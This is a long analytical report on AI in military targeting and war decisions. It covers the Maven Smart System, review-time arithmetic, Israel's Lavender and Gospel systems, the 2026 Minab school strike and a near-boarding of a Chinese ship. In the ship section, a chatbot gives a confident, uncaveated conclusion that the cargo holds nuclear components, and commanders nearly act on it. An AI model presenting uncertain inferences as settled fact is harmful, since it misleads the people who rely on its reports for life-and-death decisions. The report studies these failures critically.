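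### What Maven does and how many people it needs

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for finding and striking targets. One of the fullest public accounts of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other information on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

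Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person is supposed to check the label. The user can then see which aircraft or weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems. Maven also includes a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran. Analysts can use it to ask questions about the data in ordinary English, look for patterns over time and draft possible courses of action.

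The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises and matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely seen as the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell had the help of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but Probasco compares the number of staff.

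The comparison between the two cells has limits. The corps was firing at practice targets, and Probasco does not report how many wrong targets either cell chose. Some of the work also moved elsewhere, since at least 21 companies helped develop the software. Lyngaas writes that as data analysis and AI let the military strike more targets, it needed more people to review and approve them. The figure is good evidence that a small team can now find targets and pass them on quickly, but it gives little evidence of how many people it takes to check them.

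Probasco adds that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people did all the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed, staff and the number of targets. Probasco does describe at least one episode that concerns quality, in which soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they had time to examine its errors.

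### The pressure to adopt

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, Hegseth, the defence secretary, told staff to make AI part of their daily work. In January 2026 he issued a strategy to turn the military into an "AI-first" force. He wanted staff to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive internal rules that stood in the way, unless the law required them. One of the strategy's seven leading projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy calls for measuring and managing the speed of adoption, and states that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions.

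There is a good case for some of this pressure, because large organisations are slow to change and staff busy with old tools may never try a better one unless a superior insists. But a commander who has to show that staff are using AI is in much the same position as the coastal patrols that had to show they were searching boats. The easiest way to raise the usage figure is to use the software where it matters least. An officer who stops using a tool because it keeps making mistakes would lower the figure, even though the military should want officers to do this. Commanders could reduce the problem by also counting how often staff correct or overrule the software, and by not treating a high count as a failure.

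### Fourteen minutes or three

In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift without a break. Together they have 14,400 minutes (20 × 12 × 60). If software proposes 1,000 targets in that time, one reviewer can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each. If it proposes 5,000, the average falls to 2.88 minutes.

The averages understate the difference, because some targets need far more time than others. Suppose one in ten needs an hour, perhaps because it is near a hospital or because two records disagree. With 1,000 proposals, the 100 difficult ones would take 6,000 minutes, leaving just over nine minutes for each of the others. With 5,000 proposals, the 500 difficult ones would take 30,000 minutes, more than twice the time the reviewers have. Reviewers would have to rush or skip difficult cases even if they approved all the easy ones without looking.

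However, the headquarters could review only the most important 1,000 of the 5,000, in which case the software has given it a better list to choose from. It could also hire another 80 reviewers. The extra volume weakens review only when a commander expects the same staff to review the whole list.

The average time between strikes is easy to mistake for the time spent reviewing each target. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, including a school in the town of Minab. A writer in War on the Rocks divides the day by that number and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision, but this is only the average gap between strikes. If 20 reviewers had been on duty at all times, each working on different targets, each reviewer could have spent almost 29 minutes per target. Planners can also review fixed targets such as airfields months before a war. The pace later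 settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). People outside the military can't tell from these figures whether the review was careful without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed claims about hurried review concern two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, by most accounts, scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and the Hebrew site *Local Call* reported on Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024.

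For the second report, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved the system for wide use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man.

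If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 wrongly. Checking that each person was male would have caught very few of those errors, since most people such a system mistakes for militants are presumably men. But the sample may not have been representative, and the report does not establish how many people on the list the army attacked.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

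Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They cite a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*, and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. This usefully corrects the idea that the software was in charge, since a commander who accepts a lower score gets a longer list with more mistakes in it, even if the software calculates the scores correctly. But Dwoskin's article does not show that review was thorough. She reported that the military had reduced the human intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and cited a soldier who said that some poorly trained troops had not corroborated the predictions at all.

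It is well established that Israel used both systems and that software greatly increased its supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The error rate, the usual length of a review and the description of Lavender as a prediction system are still disputed. The accounts of review may contradict each other less than they seem to. One officer could have spent 20 seconds on each target while officers in another unit spent an hour, and both could have happened under a written rule requiring independent checks.

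### Options that nobody sees

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can check only what the software shows. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that this problem differs from automation bias. In his example of automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In the triage trap, the software shows only one target, and the commander can approve it or not but never learns what the alternatives were.

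The two problems need different remedies. Training a commander to be more sceptical helps when the commander has something to compare the recommendation with. The students in Skitka's flight simulator could have caught the aid's omissions by looking at their gauges, but a commander in the triage trap has nothing similar to check. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

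Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy's side. His team used AI to watch a hotel's cameras. A man on the other team left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera a low priority because he did not match what it had learned to look for. When another sensor later suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof. The team could recover from the error because it had kept the footage and had a separate reason to look at it.

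But people have always filtered what commanders see. The section head in the defence ministry cut the analyst's note to two sentences without any software. Without an AI filter, often nobody would look at the material at all. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of pictures from the company's satellites. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage.

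Suppose an enemy has hidden 100 missile launchers, and analysts have time to look at only 5% of the pictures. They would find about five launchers at best. Software that scans every picture and flags 80 launchers would give the commander far more options. But the 20 it misses would have something in common, probably better camouflage, and an enemy who works out what the software overlooks can hide the other launchers in the same way. The analysts' misses would be harder to exploit, because they would depend mostly on which pictures the analysts happened to open.

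A headquarters can measure this by having an analyst regularly examine a random sample of what the software ranked low. If the analyst looks carefully at 300 discarded pictures and finds no launcher, the headquarters can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded pictures contain one. That may still be a lot of launchers if the software has discarded a million pictures, but the commander would at least have an estimate.

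### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Slow review can also do harm. A missile launcher may move before anyone approves a strike on it, and then fire at a city. Supporters of AI in headquarters also argue that it can make decisions more careful by taking over tedious work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, has said that before such systems existed, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cukor has an obvious interest in that comparison, and the figures sound like rough guesses. But by his figures, if software halved the time spent collecting data and analysts used all the time saved for analysis, they would do about 17 times as much analysis.

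In 2025 the US Air Force ran experiments that compared plans made by people with those made by software. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described one in which people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while software produced ten in about ten seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and some of the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. The Air Force later reported better results from another experiment, DASH 3, in which 97% of the plans from the best software were workable, compared with 48% of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes.

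These results seriously challenge the assumption that fast plans must be worse. However, the second comparison is between the best of the software and typical human performance, and neither the software nor the people faced a real enemy trying to mislead them. A staff officer would also need to know how bad the unworkable plans were and how easily people could spot them.

Checking can also use up the time saved, as the War on the Rocks article acknowledges. Suppose it takes four minutes to check a plan. People who spend 16 minutes writing three plans and 12 minutes checking them need 28 minutes in total. Software writes ten plans almost at once, but checking them all takes 40 minutes, so the whole process takes longer. If the staff ask the software for only three plans, they finish in just over 12 minutes and could spend the quarter of an hour saved looking for a better option or checking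 the three again.

The same writer proposes using AI to help with the checking. It could look up similar past strikes, warn that an ally would object to a target, or argue against each recommendation. If software cut the average check from ten minutes to two without making it less reliable, the 20 reviewers in the hypothetical headquarters could check all 5,000 targets in 10,000 of their combined 14,400 minutes.

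Some checks will not speed up like this. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Software can find the relevant law in seconds, but deciding whether to kill an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire may take as long as it does now.

Whether the saved time goes to checking depends mainly on who decides how much work there will be. In Robodebt, the department used the time its software saved to open far more cases, and left the checking to the people it accused. An air-defence crew under attack cannot choose its pace, because the enemy sets it, but a headquarters planning strikes on buildings usually can. Faster software leaves more time to check each building if the commander has a fixed list of 200 to destroy, but any time saved will go to finding more targets if the commander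 wants to destroy as many as possible.

Review also depends on what people are rewarded for. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven, judged its developers by how efficiently it helped staff to find and strike targets. That was a sensible measure for developers, and it probably stopped them from wasting years on features that nobody needed. It would be dangerous as the only measure for the people using the tool, because a reviewer who spent half an hour finding out that a target was a clinic would get no credit for it.

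An armed force could record how long its reviewers spend on each target and how many targets they reject. If the number of targets rose fivefold and the share rejected fell from 10% to 2%, the software might have become much more accurate, or the reviewers might have stopped checking. The force could find out which by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them, as long as no strike could result from the planted errors.

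## What went wrong in two cases from the 2026 Iran war?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American intelligence still listed the building as part of a naval base. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The military was using AI in both cases. People had made the mistake about the school years earlier, and software helped the military act on it quickly. The mistake about the ship came from a chatbot.

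Most of what is known about events inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Many other outlets have repeated those reports, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. The officials may also have reasons to blame one part of the military more than another.

### The dead at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's main account, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times. The article calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

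Other counts run from 156 to nearly 200. Iranian authorities said in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch. It matched some names on lists of victims with names on body bags and caskets. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total. In April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and UN investigators cited that count in September, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Amnesty International gives the same two numbers, so it may be repeating the prosecutor's count rather than confirming it.

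An Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the early tolls because they all came from the Iranian government. The meaning of the figure 168 does seem to have changed. In March Fox gave it as the low end of Iranian claims about the total death toll, but by July other outlets were citing state media for 168 children killed. An estimate of about 120 children is easier to believe, because an official who wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to publish a lower figure than state media did.

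### How the school kept its military label

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg found that builders had apparently finished the dividing walls by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

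The label in the American targeting database, MIDB, stayed the same. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. Government auditors wrote in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies", and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and commented on them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. The comment never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

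It is unclear how explicit the comment was. Bloomberg's sources described remarks about changes to the site, while The New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. A note about a new wall would have been much easier to overlook than one about a school.

Old pictures, which people often blame for the strike, are probably only part of the explanation. The Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019 and could already have shown the walls and the playground. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had compared them with the label. The later reviewers may have looked at the building for some other purpose, or each may have assumed that an earlier reviewer had checked what it was. By 2026 planners had a firm statement that this was a naval facility,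 without the evidence for it or the analyst's comment. This was the same uncertainty absorption that kept the imaginary minister from learning about the cloud over the quay, but it took years instead of days.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

Intelligence staff knew that such records go out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of the American targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, they spent more than a year updating several thousand targets in North Korea.

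President Trump started the war before analysts had updated thousands of Iranian records, according to *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران*, a summary of CNN's July reporting in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Senior Pentagon officials were also pressing US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, to supply targets quickly. Analysts updated the most threatening sites first, such as those with missiles and aircraft, and left fixed sites like the Minab base until later. This order was sensible for tracking weapons that move, but it delayed checks on whether fixed buildings had changed use.

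Three sources told CNN that alerts in the targeting system marked some Iranian records as years old and in need of checking, and that senior officers approved strikes anyway (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could join the strike list, according to a Bulgarian account of CNN's story, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.

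Commanders may have done this partly because so many of the records were old. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the alerts may have covered a large part of the list. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carried an alert, and three of the 600 had become civilian buildings. A commander who ignored every alert would be right 99.5% of the time and could easily come to see the alerts as a formality. But if each check took an hour, 20 analysts could have checked all 600 targets in 30 working hours each. The commander could also have struck the other 400 first.

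American doctrine includes an optional further check called target vetting, in which officials look at new pictures and at any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the attack on Iran. Either the Minab site was not among them, or the officials who vetted it missed a school that anyone could have found on an online map.

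### What staff expected from Maven

The site was listed under its old label in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts now took several minutes. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account how much the software's ranking influenced the site's selection. Planners had already put the Revolutionary Guard's naval division high on their list, so any building labelled as part of it was an obvious candidate.

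Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people who knew the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not cover.

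Some operators in the Minab case seem to have assumed that the software would catch their errors, much as developers in the Patriot programme had assumed that operators would catch the software's. This diffusion of responsibility is the clearest sign that AI made a human failure worse at Minab.

This account does not fit easily with CNN's. If the targeting databases carried warnings about old records, staff had little reason to wait for Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or commanders saw them while more junior staff did not. The difference matters because better warnings would help staff who never saw any, but would do little if a commander had decided to ignore them.

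After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that it should not be on the list. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, though it does not prove that Palantir was at fault. The claim about anomalies would be more useful with figures for how many false alarms the functions raise and how many bad targets they miss. If they flag most of a long list, commanders may ignore the flags too.

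### The reviewers who were no longer there

The Pentagon had people whose job was to check whether targets were labelled correctly. It built up these civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for a threat. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many might be near a target, and suggested less risky ways to attack it.

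Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department then cut most of these jobs. Bloomberg's sources said that staff across several teams were cut by roughly 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The department's central office for the work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to the headline of Rose and Allam (2026), *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. By August, the reaction to civilian deaths had raised the prospect of partly restoring the programme.

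Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Bloomberg's sources were less sure that it would have saved the school. A map of civilian life around the base would surely have included a school that had its own website. But if each review took two hours, ten people working 12-hour days would get through 60 sites a day and need more than two weeks for 1,000 targets. One person would need more than five months. Reviewers would have had to start early or choose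 which sites to review, and they might not have put a building labelled as a naval facility first.

In a report dated 13 May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general assessed how well the department had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm (DoD OIG, 2026). The report covers the whole programme, not the strike. The department had made progress until early 2025, when the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it to have the Center of Excellence. By the end of that year it had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives, and 133 actions under them remained unfinished, according to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*.

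Hegseth never announced a decision on the proposals. Parts of the programme shut down anyway, and the inspector general warned that the department might be breaching a policy that federal law requires. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the programme. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for closing a programme that no official formally decided to close. Thompson's problem of many hands usually concerns decisions that too many people made, but it can also arise when officials let a programme lapse.

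Critics mainly say the report is too mild. The former head of harm assessments at the Center called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026), though his old job gives him a stake in the programme's reputation. Just Security notes that the new inspector general's actions and earlier affiliation with the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's political independence. It also finds that many of the report's results agree with earlier outside research. Both criticisms make it less likely that the report exaggerated the damage.

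AI has since taken over some of this work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, and that service members use Maven and another system, AskSage, to assess where civilians are. Software may be good at this, since it can compare thousands of targets with public maps in the time a person needs for one. Someone would still need the authority to take a target off the list. There is no evidence that anyone used software this way for the Minab site.

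### Would the strike have happened without AI?

The investigation's officials described an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. AI's part in them varied a good deal:

| Step | Older failure | What AI added | Likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database still called the school a naval site | Records that depended on manual updates | Nothing known | Yes |
| The 2019 comment went nowhere | Tools with no link to each other | Nothing known | Yes |
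| Later reviews did not correct the label | Reviewers trusting an existing record | Nothing known | Yes |
| Commanders ignored alerts about old data | Pressure for speed | Possibly more old records to approve at once | Probably |
| The site became a first-day target | Planners relying on the label | Target lists in minutes instead of hours | Probably |
| Staff expected Maven to find stale data | Diffusion of responsibility | Something that seemed to be checking | Less likely |
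| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team | No proven link | Yes |

A close precedent predates modern AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but chose the wrong building. Databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer who doubted the target did not manage to stop the strike.

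So an outdated label can lead a military to strike the wrong building without any AI, and the base next to the school would probably have been a target in any war with Iran. The main counterargument is that more than 1,000 targets in a day is a lot for a headquarters to prepare in a hurry, and without Maven, Centcom would have needed a far larger staff or a shorter list. A larger staff might have noticed the football pitch, and a shorter list might have left the building out. But the administration demanded an overwhelming first day, and a larger staff under the same pressure could also have copied the outdated label.

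NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* reports that a former CIA director told a conference in Delhi he believed that a human had made the decision and that AI had helped with the targeting. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, although NDTV presents it as a rejection. Bloomberg's sources said that people had trusted Maven to do a check that it was not doing, not that Maven had ordered the strike. People can make that mistake while still making every decision themselves.

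A UN fact-finding mission judged the strike by what the United States should have done, regardless of whether software was involved. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files. But the public evidence supports its finding on verification, because the United States could plainly have checked the target against an online map.

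The Pentagon's own findings are still secret. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, ordered the investigation in March and assigned it to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted the report in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the department intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence laws in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it. By early December there were no reports that it had done so. Officials said publicly that the inquiry was continuing, although Bloomberg's sources had described it as nearly complete for months.

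The full report could change several judgements in the table. For example, it might show whether the alerts covered the school or only the base next to it, and which staff saw them. It might also show whether Maven ranked the site highly on its own or just displayed a target that planners had already chosen.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN revealed the second case on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story had four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The fullest summary, Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information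 with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Commanders believed the report was accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and teams were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

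Several outlets call the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, but it could have misread something real. Many pumps, valves and metals have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and human analysts have misjudged such goods too, including the aluminium tubes that Iraq bought before the 2003 war. Anyone with the manifest could catch an invented item, but it might take an engineer to see that a listed pump was the wrong kind for a nuclear programme. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

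### What the standard format hid

In the invented defence ministry, four offices took several days to turn an analyst's doubtful observation into a statement of fact for the minister. Here, one analyst using a chatbot apparently did the same work. The chatbot drew a conclusion from fragments of evidence, and the second use of AI made that conclusion look like any other intelligence report. Commanders received a plain statement about nuclear components, without any of the doubts the evidence should have raised.

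Uncertainty absorption normally happens a little at a time, and each office that handles a report has a chance to question it. When one person does everything with a chatbot, there are fewer chances to catch a mistake. Like the commanders, the analyst received a conclusion from a system that had already combined the sources. It isn't known whether the chatbot's answer included any doubt or, if so, whether the analyst removed it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is also unclear what checks anyone made before the report went out, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had misread the evidence.

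An officer who sees the usual headings in a report assumes that somebody did the usual work. That was a fair assumption when people wrote these reports themselves, because filling in the headings took effort and required the writer to go back to the sources. A language model can fill them in within seconds for any claim it is given, and the result looks the same as a careful analyst's report. The format is therefore much weaker evidence that anyone has looked at the sources.

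A commander would have needed to know how the finding arose to judge how likely it was to be true. Suppose the chatbot always recognises nuclear components but also reports them in 1% of ordinary cargoes. If analysts use it to screen 1,000 ships and one is carrying components, it will report them on about 11 ships, and each report will have only a 9% chance of being right. Suppose instead that analysts ask only about ships that other evidence has made suspicious, and that 50 in 1,000 of those carry components. The chatbot will then report about 60 ships, and each report will have an 84% chance of being right. The reports could be worded identically in both cases, so the commander needs to know why the analyst asked about that ship, which summaries often leave out.

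### Who could have stopped the boarding sooner?

The commanders' readiness to act did not depend on AI. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so officers would have been watching for a ship with nuclear components. The crew of the Vincennes had shown that expectations can strongly shape what people believe in combat. A false report from a trusted human analyst would probably have set off the same preparations.

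American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993, without a chatbot. The United States accused the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. But in the 2026 case the chatbot produced the false identification, so AI is much more likely to have changed the outcome here than at Minab. Without the chatbot, the analyst might have read the same intelligence and found nothing worth reporting.

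One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That is possible but speculative. The Yinhe affair caused lasting anger in China but did not lead to violence. However, China had agreed to that inspection and the United States was not fighting a war in the region, so landing armed troops on a Chinese ship in 2026 would have been more dangerous. A serious diplomatic crisis seems more likely than a war, and someone could have died during the boarding.

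The late check worked because officials went back to the basis of the report. The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did much the same when they contacted the radar stations, but their procedure required them to check at once. In the ship case, it is unclear whether a rule required the check or somebody became suspicious. CNN's sources said that the military has no common standard for verifying what AI tools produce, and that similar errors had happened before. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii-based command where the intelligence on the manifest originated has commented publicly.

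Nobody has published a count of those earlier errors. By the Pentagon's figures, more than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil platform in its first five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 30 million, and one prompt in a million led to a false report that reached a commander, there would have been 30 such reports. The real rate could be far lower, since most prompts presumably concern office work. Nobody knows whether the analyst used that platform.

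A false alarm about a ship also has a good chance of being discovered, because a boarding party would eventually open the containers. A missed shipment would be much harder to discover. If a chatbot told an analyst that a shipment of nuclear components was ordinary machinery, the analyst would probably write no report, so officers would have nothing to check.

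## How could AI change a government's decision to go to war?

A president or cabinet normally decides whether to start a war, and may hear from several departments and argue for weeks first, whereas a commander usually decides whether to board a ship or strike a building. Erskine and Miller's project at the Australian National University is mainly about the decision to go to war. Governments have published very little about how AI affects that decision, so most of the evidence comes from arguments, simulated crises and experiments rather than real choices about war.

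### From the analyst to the cabinet

In the invented defence ministry, the minister now believes that the neighbouring fleet is about to attack, and the cabinet must decide whether to strike first. International law permits force in self-defence, and some governments and lawyers think this includes striking just before an expected attack. The cabinet therefore needs forecasts as well as facts. It has to judge whether the fleet will attack, whether talks could still prevent it, and what the neighbour would do after a strike. AI could affect the answers at every stage:

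| Stage | What AI could do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts assess the fleet | Translate messages, sort photographs, draft reports | Intelligence agencies already use AI for such work |
| Departments prepare options | Predict the neighbour's reaction, draft plans | The US military uses AI to draft plans for operations |
| Lawyers judge whether a strike is lawful | Find past cases, estimate how close an attack is | Very little |
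| The cabinet decides | Summarise papers, answer ministers' questions | Very little |

An error at the first stage can affect all the others. A cabinet that banned AI from its meetings would still read papers that AI models had helped to write. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements do not cover the intelligence those humans rely on.

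Some companies already sell forecasts of war. Rhombus Power, an American firm, claims that its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. One correct warning is weak evidence that the models are reliable unless we also know how many false warnings they gave. American intelligence also predicted the invasion, so a cabinet would need to know what the software added.

Erskine worries that such forecasts could affect moral and legal judgement. A cabinet that reads "83% likely to attack within ten days" might treat a hard question about self-defence as settled. She calls this the risk of "predicted permissibility". The risk is plausible, though the closest precedent, the Soviet RYaN score, is disputed.

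### What a model cannot learn from the internet

Sarah Logan argues in *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Logan, 2024) that language models would worsen two weaknesses of intelligence analysis. These are roughly a shortage of data, which she calls information scarcity, and a shortage of sound ways to draw conclusions from it, which she calls epistemic scarcity.

Logan writes, in a summary for Erskine's report to Australia's Department of Defence, that private companies control most of the data that goes into large models and have little commercial reason to share it with intelligence agencies. The agencies struggle to build their own models and cannot easily check a vendor's data for errors or tampering. Logan adds that even an agency that got the data would have mostly online text, much of it in English, which limits how well a model can judge what people elsewhere are thinking.

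The Pentagon uses commercial models, so it does depend on vendors. There is also some evidence that a model's advice varies with the language it reasons in. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, though this does not show which language produced the better judgement.

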